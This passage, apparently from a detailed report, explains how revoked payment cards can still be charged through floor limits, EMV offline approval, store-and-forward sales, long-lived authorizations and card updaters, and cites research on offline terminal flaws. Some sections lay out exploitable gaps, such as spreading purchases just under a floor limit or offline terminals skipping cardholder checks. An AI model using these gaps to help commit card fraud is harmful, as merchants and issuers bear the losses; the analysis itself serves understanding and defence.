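NMI adds that floor limits are now allowed only for specific merchant categories, which it doesn't name, and are unlikely to rise above £0 for others. In the United States, merchants generally send every purchase for authorization, though Visa's public rules don't list a US floor limit that would confirm this. Visa does require online authorization for cash back wherever a merchant offers it.

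The last two rows of the table describe forms of deferred authorization rather than true floor limits. An airline selling headphones in flight has to request authorization after landing, whatever the price, and transit operators have their own rules for travel that starts before approval.

At some contactless-only toll booths, Visa caps the payment at the amount it uses for small purchases that need no PIN, which is again different from a floor limit. A more direct exception applies in Europe to certain cards in the Visa Drive programme, which are for vehicle expenses. If such a card pays for a toll or parking and the merchant fails to obtain a required authorization, the issuer cannot dispute the charge on that ground. The merchant must still request authorization when it is required, but the issuer loses its usual means of enforcing this.

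### Ten purchases just under the limit

Suppose a country still has a floor limit of $50. An issuer revokes a stolen card on Monday morning, and by evening ten shops have each accepted it for $49 without requesting authorization. The total is $490, because a floor limit doesn't cap combined spending at different shops.

None of the shops would notice anything odd about one $49 sale, and an acquirer that serves only one or two of them would be no more likely to notice. Visa forbids merchants, with some exceptions, to split a single sale across several receipts, so a shop can't turn a $90 sale into two that escape the limit. That rule doesn't apply to these ten sales because they are separate.

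The issuer is the first party likely to recognize the pattern, but it can't do so until the charges reach it through clearing. Visa gives acquirers up to five calendar days to process most in-person purchases, so some of the charges might arrive on Tuesday and the last ones near the weekend. By then the issuer can see ten charges on an account it has already blocked, but the customer has had the goods since Monday.

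Who pays depends on the date, the list and the floor limit:

| Circumstances | Who bears the $490 under Visa's authorization disputes |
|---|---|
| Before 13 April 2024, card not yet on the bulletin | Issuer |
| Before 13 April 2024, card on the bulletin and dispute right applies | Acquirer |
| Since then, floor limit still $50 | Issuer |
| Floor limit zero, shops fail to request authorization | Acquirer |

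The issuer might try a fraud dispute instead. Visa's general fraud dispute for in-person purchases requires the issuer to certify that the cardholder denies taking part, and it fails if the terminal read the card electronically. The separate disputes for chip technology could still move the loss to the acquirer of a shop with outdated equipment. If the issuer revoked the card because the customer stopped paying their bills, and the customer then made the purchases themselves, there would be no fraud to dispute and the issuer would have to collect from the customer.

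A chip that keeps a running total of offline spending can reduce the loss. If the ten purchases were contactless payments of 49 Singapore dollars each, made in Singapore, and the total started at zero, the first four would bring it to 196. The fifth would bring it to 245, above the cap of 200, so that purchase would have to go online, where the issuer could decline it. The loss would then be 196 Singapore dollars instead of 490.

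Floor limits also affect who pays for chip purchases approved offline. Visa lets the issuer dispute the lack of an authorization only for the amount above the floor limit. With a limit of $50, the issuer could recover $10 of a $60 purchase and nothing of a $49 one. With a limit of zero, it could apparently recover the full amount of either, so a merchant that skips the authorization request risks its acquirer's money, and probably its own, on every sale.

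## Offline approval by chip card and terminal

A chip card and a shop's terminal can approve a purchase between them without contacting the issuer. The terminal runs checks and proposes an outcome, and the chip either agrees or returns a stricter one. Most checks concern the card's authenticity, the amount and the card's recent use. Only an optional list of blocked cards in the terminal, or a block that the issuer has already written to the chip, can directly reveal a revocation.

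The procedure is part of EMV, the worldwide standard for chip cards. EMVCo, a consortium of six card networks, maintains the standard. *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) sets out the steps for inserted cards. Contactless payments broadly follow the same steps, but each network has its own variant.

### What the chip's signature proves

The terminal first tests whether the card is genuine, a step called offline data authentication. On most modern cards, the chip holds a private key that never leaves it. The issuer has signed a certificate for the matching public key, and the network has signed one for the issuer. The terminal sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the terminal checks the signature and the certificates against its stored copy of the network's key.

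There are several versions of the test, and the terminal picks the strongest one that it and the card both support.

| Method | What a successful test establishes |
|---|---|
| Static (SDA) | The issuer signed the data on the card |
| Dynamic (DDA) | The data are authentic and the chip holds the right private key |
| Combined (CDA) and its newer counterpart XDA | The same, and nobody altered certain data on the way between chip and terminal |

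A successful dynamic or combined test proves that the chip is genuine, but not that the account is still open. The issuer created the keys and certificates when it made the card, and closing the account does not change them.

Hofmeier and colleagues warn readers not to confuse offline data authentication with the similarly named offline authorization, which is the decision to accept the purchase. A terminal can authenticate a card offline and still request approval from the issuer, and many do.

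The terminal also checks that the card has not expired. Expiry is the only limit on a card's life that works at every terminal without an update from the issuer, but a card revoked three years before its expiry date will keep passing this check for those three years.

### What the terminal checks about the purchase

The next group of checks is called terminal risk management. According to EMVCo, it is partly meant to make chip cards go online periodically, to protect against "threats that might be undetectable in an offline ...". A revocation fits that description well. The terminal records the result of each check as a flag in a field called the Terminal Verification Results and decides later what to do about the flags.

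The terminal sets a flag if the purchase amount equals or exceeds the floor limit. A terminal may also keep a short log of approved purchases. If the same card appears in the log, the terminal adds the card's most recent logged purchase to the current one before comparing the total with the limit, so two $60 purchases at one terminal would exceed a limit of $100. The log covers only that terminal, so it would make no difference to the ten purchases at ten shops in the previous section's example. The standard leaves the log's length to the manufacturer or the acquirer.

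With a floor limit of zero, every purchase gets the flag. The flag normally sends the purchase to the issuer, but it doesn't by itself determine what happens if the terminal has no connection.

The terminal can also count how many purchases the card has made since it last went online. The chip numbers its transactions and stores the number of the last one that went online. The terminal subtracts that number from the current one and compares the difference with two limits that the issuer set on the chip. Above the lower limit, the purchase should go online if possible. Above the upper limit, the issuer may want the terminal to refuse any purchase that can't go online. If the issuer left either limit off the chip, the terminal skips this check.

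The most important check for revocation is a lookup in an exception file, which a terminal may not have. Under EMVCo's *EMV 4.3 Book 4 Cardholder, Attendant, and Acquirer Interface Requirements* (2011), a terminal "may support an exception file". If it has one, it must look up the card and set a flag when it finds a match. A terminal without the file can still comply with this part of the standard, but it cannot recognize a revoked card unless the chip itself carries a block. Book 4 also leaves networks and acquirers to decide how often to update the file.

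### Random selection

Some purchases below the floor limit go online by chance. The network sets a target percentage for small purchases, a threshold amount and a maximum percentage. Below the threshold, every purchase has the same chance of selection. Between the threshold and the floor limit, the chance rises in a straight line from the target to the maximum. EMVCo gives the formula, which for an amount in that upper range is:

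selection percentage = target + (maximum − target) × (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold)

Suppose the floor limit is $100, the threshold $40, the target 20 percent and the maximum 80 percent. A purchase of $70 is halfway between the threshold and the floor limit, so its selection percentage is 20 + 60 × 30/60, or 50 percent. The terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and selects the purchase if the number is 50 or less. The actual chance of selection is therefore 50 in 99, slightly more than 50 percent.

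If someone makes five purchases of $70 at five different terminals, the chance that all five stay offline is about 3 percent. The chance is about 32 percent at $30 each, which is below the threshold, and about 0.03 percent at $99 each. Random selection is therefore good at catching a revoked card used for larger sums, but rather weak for small ones.

Selection helps only if the terminal can reach the issuer, or at least a network whose stand-in service has an up-to-date exception file. Offline-only terminals don't have to support selection.

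### How the flags become a decision

The terminal then compares its flags with the issuer's action codes, which are stored on the chip, and the acquirer's, which are stored in the terminal. Each set has three codes, and each code has one position for every flag. The terminal acts on a flag if either party has marked it in the relevant code.

| Action code | Effect of a marked flag | If the issuer's code is missing |
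|---|---|---|
| Denial | Decline at once, without going online | The terminal assumes no flags are marked |
| Online | Send the purchase to the issuer | It assumes all flags are marked |
| Default | Decline if the terminal cannot go online | It assumes all flags are marked |

The terminal checks the codes in that order. It uses the default codes only when it needed to go online but couldn't, or when it has no online capability. If no marked flag is set, it proposes an offline approval.

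A match in the terminal's exception file only sets another flag. A listed card is sure to be declined only if the issuer or the acquirer has marked that flag in the denial code. If they have marked it only in the online code, a connected terminal will send the transaction to the issuer, which stops the card as long as the issuer responds, but a disconnected terminal could still propose approval. If neither has marked it in any code, the terminal can approve the purchase even after finding the card on its list. An acquirer that distributes lists of blocked cards should therefore check the action codes as well as the lists.

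The default codes also determine whether a zero floor limit prevents offline approval during an outage. With a zero limit, every purchase carries the floor-limit flag. If the issuer or acquirer has marked that flag in its default code, the terminal declines when it can't connect. Otherwise the purchase may still go through offline. Book 3 allows this even at an online-only terminal. Such a terminal may decline without checking the default codes, but if it checks them, it can end up requesting offline approval.

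When a chip has no action codes, the terminal applies assumed values under which any flag sends the purchase online, or stops it if there is no connection. Issuers that want their cards to work in more places have to relax these values deliberately. Each flag they leave unmarked in the default code is a condition under which they accept the purchase without a current check.

### The chip's answer

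The terminal sends its proposed decision to the chip, which runs its own checks and returns one of three cryptograms, codes that only the issuer can check. A transaction certificate approves the purchase offline, a request cryptogram signals that the terminal should go online, and the third type declines the purchase.

The chip can make the outcome stricter than the terminal requests, but not more lenient. If the terminal requests offline approval, the chip may accept the request, require online authorization or decline the transaction. If the terminal requests online authorization, the chip can't approve the transaction offline. An issuer can therefore limit its exposure through its own cards without relying on the settings of millions of terminals. It has to set those limits before the card leaves the factory or change them later through a terminal.

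EMVCo's Book 4 makes an exception for terminals with a human attendant, which may offer a function that forces acceptance even after the chip has declined. It leaves the networks to decide whether attendants may use the function. Where a network allows it, an attendant can override both the chip's limits and a block on the chip. Acquirers can prevent this by disabling the function.

### The chip's own counters

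Each issuer decides what its chips check internally, but Book 3 includes an optional common design that shows what a well-equipped chip can do. The chip keeps a count of offline purchases and a running total of their value, with a lower and an upper limit for each. Past a lower limit, the chip requires purchases to go online if the terminal is capable of it. Past an upper limit, it declines any purchase that can't go online. Issuers may make an exception for unattended offline-only terminals, such as some parking meters.

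The effect on the five $70 purchases depends on the count when they began. Suppose the count was zero, the lower limit is three and every terminal has a working connection.

| Purchases in a row | Chance that all stay offline, random selection only | With a lower limit of three as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 6% | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | 0 |

With random selection alone, a revoked card would be accepted for an average of 0.98 purchases before the first one goes online. The counter lowers that average only to 0.86, but it also sets a firm maximum, in this case three purchases or $210, which random selection alone does not.

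If the terminals are all disconnected, the fourth purchase cannot be sent online as the lower limit requires, so the upper limit sets the maximum. With an upper limit of five, the chip could approve five purchases, worth $350, and would decline the sixth. A limit on total value can stop the series sooner, as with the Asia-Pacific limits on contactless spending described earlier.

These figures apply between one online contact with the issuer and the next. A successful online purchase usually resets the chip's counters to zero, which restores the full offline allowance. The worst time to revoke a card is therefore just after an ordinary approved online purchase. Revocation is quite likely then, because a suspicious purchase often prompts it.

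In stand-in processing, the network answers for the issuer, and its reply to the chip can carry a marker showing that a proxy created it. In the common design, the issuer decides in advance whether the chip should then leave its counters unchanged, add the purchase to them, raise them to their upper limits or reset them to zero. Only the reset would let a stand-in approval of a revoked card also renew the card's allowance for offline purchases.

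### Why a blocking command arrives late

Book 3 defines three commands that let the issuer block one payment application on the chip, unblock it, or permanently disable every application on the card. A blocked application declines every proposed purchase, so the block works even at a terminal that has been offline for a week.

The issuer can deliver the command only when someone uses the card in a purchase that goes online. It puts the command in a script, a small package attached to its reply to an authorization request, and the terminal passes the script to the chip. *Issuer script processing*, from the payment terminal maker ID TECH, explains that the script is encrypted between issuer and card and that the terminal cannot interpret it.

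Suppose an issuer revokes a card on Monday. On Tuesday the card and a terminal approve a $20 purchase offline, and on Wednesday a terminal sends a $70 purchase to the issuer. The issuer declines the $70 purchase and attaches a blocking command to the reply. From then on the chip refuses offline purchases as well. The command only prevents later offline purchases, since Tuesday's had already been approved and the issuer would have declined Wednesday's anyway.

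Delivery can also fail. The terminal reports the outcome of each script, so the issuer can retry a command that the chip didn't carry out. Delivery is probably harder with contactless payments. Hofmeier and colleagues describe how Visa designed its contactless protocol to let the customer take the card away quickly, and the card may be back in a wallet by the time the issuer replies. If the card goes online while the issuer is down, the stand-in service's reply presumably won't contain a script that is waiting on the issuer's computer.

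Blocking the chip is poorly suited to a temporary suspension. If the owner freezes a card on Friday and lifts the freeze on Monday, the issuer can restore the account record at once, but the chip declines everything until an unblocking command reaches it through a terminal. Under the common design in Book 3, the issuer's reply can instead instruct the chip to go online at the next purchase, or can raise its offline counters to their upper limits. Either way, the card still works at a connected terminal, where the issuer can approve or decline the purchase according to the card's current status. With the counters at their limits, the chip would also refuse purchases at nearly all disconnected terminals. These instructions travel in the same reply as a script would, so they arrive no sooner.

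### Mastercard's rule on offline approvals

Once the chip approves a purchase, the shop has a transaction certificate and the acquirer can send the purchase to clearing. Mastercard requires the issuer to accept a chip purchase that the acquirer clears after an offline authorization. In the example above, the $20 purchase from Tuesday might reach the issuer on Thursday, three days after the issuer revoked the card. The issuer would recognize the card as revoked but still have to accept the charge, unless another dispute right applied, such as one for fraud.

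The rule treats the chip's approval as the issuer's own. This has some logic, because the issuer programmed the chip and chose how much it could approve alone. An issuer that wants less risk can set lower limits or issue cards that always require online approval. But the shop has little financial reason to keep its list of blocked cards current if the issuer must pay for the transactions the list would have stopped.

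The warning about later declines from Hofmeier and colleagues, noted at the start, seems to concern a form of store-and-forward, which the next section covers. In that procedure, the issuer receives the transaction data later and can refuse the payment, so the merchant can lose the money. Under Mastercard's rule, by contrast, the purchase already counts as authorized when the acquirer presents it. Shops tend to call both procedures "offline", so working out who will pay for a purchase on a revoked card requires knowing which one the terminal performs.

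### Phone wallets and plastic cards

A phone can check its user's fingerprint, face or passcode before it pays, whereas a plastic card relies on the terminal to collect a PIN. If the terminal is offline, the chip can compare the PIN with its own record. Small contactless card purchases usually need no PIN.

For this reason, some payment companies treat phones as safer than cards for offline payments. In *More is Less* (USENIX Security 2025), Pavlides, Clee and colleagues studied a portable terminal from Square. While offline, the terminal accepted contactless plastic cards in the United States but was supposed to accept only phone wallets in the United Kingdom.

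How much this check helps depends on the reason for the revocation. If the owner has lost the phone, a thief who can't unlock it usually can't pay, whether or not the terminal has received notice of the loss. However, wallets waive the check for some public transport payments, and Google Pay has waived it for some other small payments. If the issuer closed the account because the owner stopped paying, the owner can still pass the check, which doesn't test whether the payment token is active.

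As long as the token remains on the phone, the phone can presumably produce a valid signature for a disconnected terminal, just as a revoked plastic card can. But a phone has its own connection, so a wallet can in principle remove or disable the token without waiting for the next purchase. It cannot do this if the phone is switched off, out of coverage or in flight mode from the revocation until the purchase.

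Tokens also create a problem for the terminal's exception file. The terminal identifies a card by data such as its account number, but a phone presents a token number instead. Only the network's records connect the two numbers, and a disconnected terminal can't consult them, so a list that contains only the stolen card's number won't match a token for the same account. Whoever compiles the list has to add every token number as well, or use an identifier that the card and its tokens share. EMV has one, the Payment Account Reference, but it would help only if cards, phones and terminals all supported it.

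### What researchers have found

Most research on offline chip payments concerns dishonest customers who interfere with the messages between card and terminal. These attacks are a separate problem from revocation, because a revoked card can produce a valid signature without any interference. The studies are still useful because they show which checks a disconnected terminal actually performs.

In 2020, some of the researchers behind the later survey by Hofmeier and colleagues built a formal model of EMV, a description precise enough for a computer to search for message sequences that break a stated rule. The search showed that a terminal could follow the standard and still accept an offline purchase that the issuer should decline later, after the customer has left. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test this on real terminals. The survey traces the flaw to the static and dynamic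 forms of offline data authentication, which don't protect the code that the chip computes for the issuer. The combined form does, so terminals and cards that use it avoid this flaw.

The 2025 survey generalizes the underlying concern into a requirement called "no delayed decline": the issuer should not refuse a purchase that the terminal has accepted. A stronger signature can satisfy this requirement for forgeries but not for revoked credentials. Mastercard's rule satisfies it by making the issuer pay, but does not narrow the revocation gap.

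Hofmeier and colleagues also report experiments in which many terminals were not set to decline outright when the combined signature check failed. The standard recommends that acquirers mark such failures in the online and default codes but makes no recommendation for the denial code. The finding concerns forged or altered data, but an exception file depends on the same kind of settings. It would be worth testing whether terminals that hold such a file decline the cards listed in it.

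Pavlides and colleagues' tests of live equipment provide the most direct evidence of how a check can be missed offline. They found that for large contactless Mastercard payments, the network's or bank's computers, rather than the terminal, checked whether the phone had verified its user. If the terminal is offline, nobody performs this check until it reconnects, which may be days later. The researchers got Square's offline terminal to accept plastic card payments above the contactless limit without verifying the cardholder. The payments failed when the terminal went back online. In a real shop, the merchant would have borne the loss, with no way through Square's system to recover the money or pursue the cardholder.

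The terminal also had trouble telling phones from plastic cards, because it relied on a feature that only indirectly indicated a phone. The remedy was to have the terminal check certified information that the card or phone already supplies. The researchers used a formal model to confirm that this would stop the attacks they had found with plastic cards. Square paused offline contactless payments in the United Kingdom while it worked on the problem, and between October 2023 and February 2024 it fixed the faults they had reported in its terminals.

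After a software update, the terminal didn't verify the signed data in some offline Visa payments, and the researchers showed that it would accept a payment with no genuine card present. The remedy is to verify the signature every time and decline the payment if it is missing. They reported the fault in May 2024. According to the paper's introduction, Square has implemented the recommended fixes, but the summary table lists this one as unfinished, with Square and Visa still working on it, so its status at publication isn't entirely clear.

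The researchers chose this terminal partly because it was the only offline-capable one they could get in the United Kingdom without registering a company, and other manufacturers' terminals may do better or worse. But the cause of the Mastercard result isn't specific to Square. Mastercard had no publicly defined field that an offline terminal could use to confirm that a phone had verified its user, and the researchers consider other offline terminals exposed to the same problem. Similarly, a terminal without a connection or an exception file has no field from which to read account status.

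The merchant's cap on offline payments limited the damage in these tests. Square set it at £100 by default, and merchants could raise it to £25,000. The same cap applies when the card is genuine but revoked, so a shop could lose up to £100 on one offline sale at the default setting and up to £25,000 at the maximum.

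## Purchases authorized late and charges cleared after revocation

In deferred authorization, or store-and-forward, the customer leaves with the goods before anyone has approved the sale, unlike in an offline chip approval, where the chip approves it on the issuer's behalf. When the merchant reconnects and requests authorization, the issuer declines the request if it has revoked the card, and the merchant loses the money.

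A merchant can also charge a revoked card using an approval that the issuer gave before the revocation. Such an approval can stay valid for up to 30 days, even though any new request on the card would fail.

### Selling first and asking later

Visa lets merchants defer an authorization request that they can't send at the time of the sale because of a connection failure, a system fault or "other limitations". The merchant must label the request as deferred and send it within 24 hours of the transaction date. Commuter transport, passenger railways and bus lines have four days. The issuer can tell from the label that the customer probably has the goods already.

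Adyen's *Offline payments*, a guide for merchants that use the Dutch payment company's terminals, covers both offline chip approval and store-and-forward. In store-and-forward, the terminal accepts the sale "without any verification", apart from checks such as those on the amount and the number of sales already waiting. If a merchant has enabled both, the terminal tries offline chip approval first.

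Store-and-forward is therefore a fallback for sales that the chip has not approved. Adyen's terminals report such a sale with the text "Failed go online offline declined". The chip's offline counters can stop repeated purchases on a revoked card, but they do not necessarily stop repeated store-and-forward sales. Mastercard similarly lets acquirers process sales that its chips declined at offline-only terminals on planes, trains and ships, provided the terminal recommends approval and the customer has entered the right PIN. The acquirer then risks a chargeback, in which the issuer returns the charge. A merchant that wants the chip's refusal to be final can enable offline chip approval and leave store-and-forward off.

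PayPal's *What are Offline payments?* and a help page from the financial company Revolut describe their own versions of store-and-forward. The limits differ quite a lot:

| Provider | Limit on one sale | Limit on waiting sales | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adyen | Set with the merchant | A number of sales per terminal, set with the merchant | 24 hours in a row on phones and similar devices |
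| PayPal | $1,000 | $10,000 per device | 24 hours from the first offline sale, then no new ones |
| Revolut | Set by the merchant | None stated | 24 hours, after which unsent sales expire |

All three providers make the merchant liable for sales that the issuer later declines. Revolut and PayPal also make the merchant liable for sales that expire before the merchant sends them, so a merchant that reconnects too late can lose money even if the card is valid.

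The caps limit a merchant's losses but don't limit the charges to any one card. PayPal counts each device separately, so a shop with five devices could have $50,000 in sales awaiting authorization. A revoked card could be used for several of those sales, or in several shops, without any device reaching its cap.

Most deferred requests succeed. Adyen puts the approval rate at 95 percent in some industries and several percentage points higher in others. The shop is left unpaid for sales that fail. Revoked cards probably explain only a small part of these failures, since issuers also decline for lack of funds. Adyen can retry failed sales automatically for a calendar month, except those flagged as fraud. A retry can succeed if the customer's salary arrives in the meantime, but it shouldn't succeed on a permanently closed account.

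PayPal advises merchants to reconnect within a few hours and, for security reasons, not to tell customers that a payment is going through offline. Not telling them presumably keeps people with bad cards from learning when cards aren't being checked.

### The issuer decides on the card's later status

Suppose a shop's terminal is offline from 9:00 to 15:00 and the issuer revokes a card at 10:00. A sale on that card at 11:00 fails when the terminal reconnects. A sale at 9:30 can fail too, even though the card was still good when the customer paid, because the request doesn't reach the issuer until 15:00, when the account is already blocked.

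Deferred authorization can therefore cause sales made before a revocation to be declined, as well as letting purchases through after it. The 9:30 customer may be the card's rightful owner, who bought lunch and then lost the card, and the shop would have to find that customer to get paid. An issuer could approve sales made before the revocation, but after a theft it often can't tell whether the owner or the thief made them, and it loses no money by declining.

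A suspension can produce the reverse error. If the owner freezes the card at 10:00 and unfreezes it at 14:00, the issuer will probably approve a sale made at 11:00 but submitted at 15:00, although it would have declined a live request at 11:00. Adyen's month of retries makes this more likely, because a freeze of a week or two can end before the retries do. To prevent this, the issuer would have to check the card's status at the time of the sale, not just its current status.

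### Fares that operators add up and charge later

Public transport operators defer authorization because a fare gate has to open quickly. They can also add several rides together and submit one charge, which causes a second delay, because a separate card payment for every bus ride would be expensive.

Under Mastercard's general rule, which some regions modify, the transit operator sends an authorization request for any amount, either at the first tap or afterwards. Once the issuer approves it, the operator can combine later taps of the same card into one charge. To keep its chargeback protection, the operator must submit the charge within 14 calendar days of the first tap and keep the total within a limit that Mastercard sets by location. If the issuer approves the request on Monday and revokes the card on Tuesday, the operator can still add rides from Wednesday and Thursday to the same charge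 unless it checks again. The rule for Maestro cards is explicit that later taps don't go to the issuer, but the operator has only three days to total them.

Transport is also an exception to the principle that a merchant loses the money after a decline. If the issuer declines a deferred request for a ride and the operator can't recover the fare, Mastercard's First Ride Risk framework lets the acquirer claim it anyway, up to a limit for each country. Under a comparable Visa rule, the issuer can dispute a fare it declined only if it exceeds a set limit. An issuer may therefore have to pay for a bus ride on a card it revoked the day before, but the sums are small.

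### How long an approval stays valid

For most other purchases, the issuer approves the amount before the customer gets anything. The merchant's time limit for turning that approval into a charge then becomes important.

Mastercard distinguishes preauthorizations from final authorizations. A merchant uses a preauthorization when the amount is an estimate or the sale may still fall through, for example if an item is out of stock. The acquirer then has 30 calendar days from the approval to present the charge. A final authorization is for the exact amount of a sale the merchant expects to complete, and the acquirer has seven days to present the charge.

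Visa used to set one time limit for completing a purchase and a second, consecutive one for processing it. A hotel had up to 31 days to complete a stay after an approval for an estimated amount, and its acquirer generally had another eight days to process the charge, so a charge could arrive more than five weeks after the approval. On 13 April 2024 Visa replaced both limits with a single period that starts on the day of the approval. *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023), a Visa notice to US acquirers, presents the change as a simplification that also helps issuers manage the money they hold for pending purchases. Visa now gives the issuer an expected clearing date with each request, so an issuer that revokes a card can look up roughly when the card's open approvals should become charges.

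| Purchase | Mastercard, June 2025 | Visa, from 13 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, cruise or car rental, estimated amount | 30 days | 30 days |
| Tool, bicycle or furniture rental, estimated amount | 30 days | 10 days |
| Online purchase by the customer | 7 days if final, 30 if preauthorized | 10 days, or 30 with a special marker outside the United States |
| Ordinary purchase in a shop | 7 days if final | 5 days |
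| Charge that the merchant starts, such as a subscription | 7 days if final | 5 days |

Some local deadlines are shorter. Both networks generally allow no more than four days to submit domestic purchases in India, and Visa requires acquirers to submit most contactless purchases between European countries within two days.

A much shorter period is workable for some purchases because they finish sooner than a hotel stay, which may last weeks. Mastercard voids a Maestro preauthorization, with some exceptions, if the issuer doesn't receive the final amount within 20 minutes. Filling a tank takes minutes, and Visa gives a fuel station two hours after approval to send the final amount or cancel the preauthorization.

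Mastercard lets a merchant extend a preauthorization by sending another one for the same purchase. A request for zero extends only the time, and a larger request also adds to the amount. Under Visa's rules, requesting a further amount doesn't extend the time. Mastercard's extensions can give a merchant longer to charge a credential that has since been revoked, but each one also gives the issuer a new chance to decline. If the issuer declines, the first approval presumably remains valid until its own 30 days are up, so the refusal is mainly a warning to the merchant.

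Mastercard lets a preauthorization protect charges with no time limit in one case, when the merchant or the acquirer finances a purchase in instalments and the preauthorization is properly marked. The issuer could revoke the card after the second instalment and still have no authorization-related ground for returning the tenth. The customer usually has the goods by then, so it is too late to stop delivery and the dispute is about money.

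### One approval, several parcels

A merchant may also split an approval into several charges. Mastercard lets the acquirer link partial charges to a single approval. One code marks a partial charge and another marks the last one, which closes the approval. Visa allows this mainly for airlines, cruise lines and remote sellers that ship an order in several parcels. The seller must tell the customer the amount of each shipment.

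Suppose a shop gets a Mastercard preauthorization for an online order of three $100 items. It ships the first on day 2, the issuer revokes the card on day 5, and the shop ships the other two on days 10 and 20. All three charges fall within the preauthorization's 30 days, so the shop is protected from a chargeback for lack of approval and has no reason to check the card again. If it had sent a zero-amount status inquiry before each shipment, it could have held back the remaining $200 of goods.

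Approvals that a merchant no longer needs are a smaller problem, because both networks tell merchants to cancel them. Visa requires merchants to reverse an approval within 24 hours of the sale being cancelled or, failing that, within 24 hours of the approval expiring. According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026), Mastercard charges a fee for preauthorizations that are not cleared or reversed within 30 days. The fee already applied elsewhere when it took effect in Europe in October 2026. It is 0.28 percent for amounts of €12 or more, which comes to €1.40 on a €500 approval.

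Mastercard now also gives merchants a small incentive to clear charges promptly. Fiserv's *Fall 2026 Card Brand Updates* lists fees, in force since April 2026, of 0.006 percent on charges that arrive 24 to 72 hours after a final authorization and 0.015 percent on those that arrive after 72 to 168 hours. On a $500 purchase, the fees are 3 cents and 7.5 cents. A merchant with millions of sales might submit its batches sooner to avoid them, but a small shop probably won't notice them.

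### Charges with no valid approval

Merchants sometimes submit charges that the issuer declined, whose approval has expired, or for which they never requested authorization. Revoking the card doesn't reliably prevent these charges from clearing. Until April 2024, Visa had a specific dispute type for late charges that acquirers had processed to accounts marked "closed", "credit problem" or "fraud", which suggests that clearing did not reliably stop them. Normally, the issuer pays at settlement and must then recover the money through a dispute. In the meantime, it can choose whether to put the charge on the customer's statement.

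For purchases since 13 April 2024, the issuer's main rights under Visa's rules are these:

| What happened | Dispute | Amount the issuer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant completed the sale after a decline | 11.2, Declined Authorization | Generally all of it |
| The merchant needed an approval and never got one | 11.3, No Authorization/Late Presentment | Generally all of it |
| The issuer approved, but the charge came too late | 11.3 | Generally all of it |
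| The charge was larger than the approval allowed | 11.3 | The excess |

The issuer must dispute the charge within 75 days of its processing date. Visa's old condition for late charges, 12.1, allowed 120 days, but unless the charge was more than 180 days late, the issuer had to certify that the account was closed or had a credit or fraud problem. Visa merged 12.1 into condition 11.3 and dropped the certification requirement, so an issuer can now return a late charge on a card that its owner has only frozen. Mastercard still requires issuers to accept late charges on accounts in good standing.

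Under condition 11.2, an issuer loses the dispute if a later request for the same purchase succeeds, unless its earlier refusal was one of four pickup responses, such as those for lost and stolen cards. Suppose an issuer declines a purchase on a closed account with code 46 and then goes offline, and the merchant retries despite Visa's ban on doing so. If stand-in processing approves the retry, the issuer can no longer win a dispute under condition 11.2, because 46 isn't one of the four codes.

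US debit purchases made with a PIN have their own rule for adjustments, which are corrections that include charges from a merchant whose connection was down. Grounds for disputing an adjustment include that it reached a closed, credit-problem or fraud account more than 10 days after the purchase, or that it reached any account more than 45 days after. Neither ground covers an adjustment that reaches a closed account a week after the purchase.

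Mastercard has begun to charge for unapproved transactions. Complete Merchant Solutions' *Fee Adjustments* (2026), a notice from a US payment processor, reports a fee of $0.09 from April 2026 for each US charge that an acquirer submits without an approved authorization. That fee is too small to deter anyone from submitting a $60 charge. A second measure is a stronger deterrent. According to Fiserv, since October 2026 a merchant can owe $25 when an issuer returns a remote purchase for an authorization-related reason, and another $50 if the case goes to arbitration. The merchant gets the $25 back if it proves that it had a valid approval.

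A network can also stop the charge itself. Merchant Cost Consulting's *Credit Card Merchant Fees* describes a Mastercard programme, introduced in July 2025, for cards that issuers choose to enrol. Mastercard compares each charge with the approval and can reject the charge before settlement if the amount or the merchant's category doesn't match. This would catch a charge that has no approval, but not one that matches an approval from the day before the revocation.

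### Subscriptions and replacement cards

Each monthly subscription payment normally needs a new authorization, so if the issuer has revoked the card, the next request fails. The merchant cannot rely on the approval for last month's payment, because it covered only that payment and has usually expired.

A merchant's permission to charge a card can still move to a new card. Visa requires issuers in many countries to enrol most of their consumer cards in its updater service. In the United States, the exceptions include commercial cards, prepaid cards and single-use card numbers. The issuer must report a new number within two business days of activating it, and only if a charge to it could succeed.

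So if an issuer revokes a stolen card on Monday and activates its replacement on Wednesday, it has to send the new number by Friday. A streaming service enrolled in the updater can then charge the replacement the next month, and the issuer has no reason to refuse a valid card. The rule applies once the issuer activates the number, even if the customer hasn't received the card. That might explain the complaint, mentioned earlier, about a charge on a replacement that hadn't arrived.

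The rules for notices favour letting charges continue. An issuer may send a "closed account" notice only if it will never reopen the account under that number. A freeze doesn't qualify, so the merchant learns of it only when a charge fails. A customer who doesn't want merchants to receive the new number has to tell the issuer, which can then send an "opt-out" notice. The issuer can also decide to withhold the number for risk reasons and send a notice for the merchant to contact the cardholder instead. The contact notice is useful to someone revoking a card to end a stream of charges because the cardholder doesn't have to request it.

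Merchants have growing reasons to use updaters. PayPal reports that in April 2026 Visa added its updater to a bundle in the United States that has a single fee per authorization attempt, so merchants there pay for it whether or not they use it. According to TabaPay's *Upcoming Billing Change*, Mastercard adds a $0.09 fee to a recurring charge in the United States and Canada if the merchant uses outdated card details when the updater has had new ones for at least 10 days. The fee applies even if the issuer declines the charge. Cancelling a card is therefore becoming less likely to end a subscription by itself.

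Visa's Stop Payment Service lets a participating issuer block certain payments to a merchant while the card keeps working elsewhere. The issuer records the instruction and must keep it up to date. It has to obtain the request from the cardholder, so the service suits a cardholder who wants to end one subscription better than an issuer or a public authority acting alone. Paya's *Card Brand Fees April 2023* (2023) lists separate decline codes for a stop payment order, a revoked permission and the revocation of all permissions, all of which incur a fee if the merchant retries the payment. Since these codes are responses to authorization requests, an issuer should confirm that the service also blocks charges that arrive without one.

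### A hotel stay and a computing job

A guest checks into a hotel on day 0 for 20 nights at $100 each. The hotel requests a preauthorization for $2,000, and the issuer approves it. On day 1 the issuer revokes the card. On day 20 the guest leaves, and the charge for $2,000 reaches the issuer the same day.

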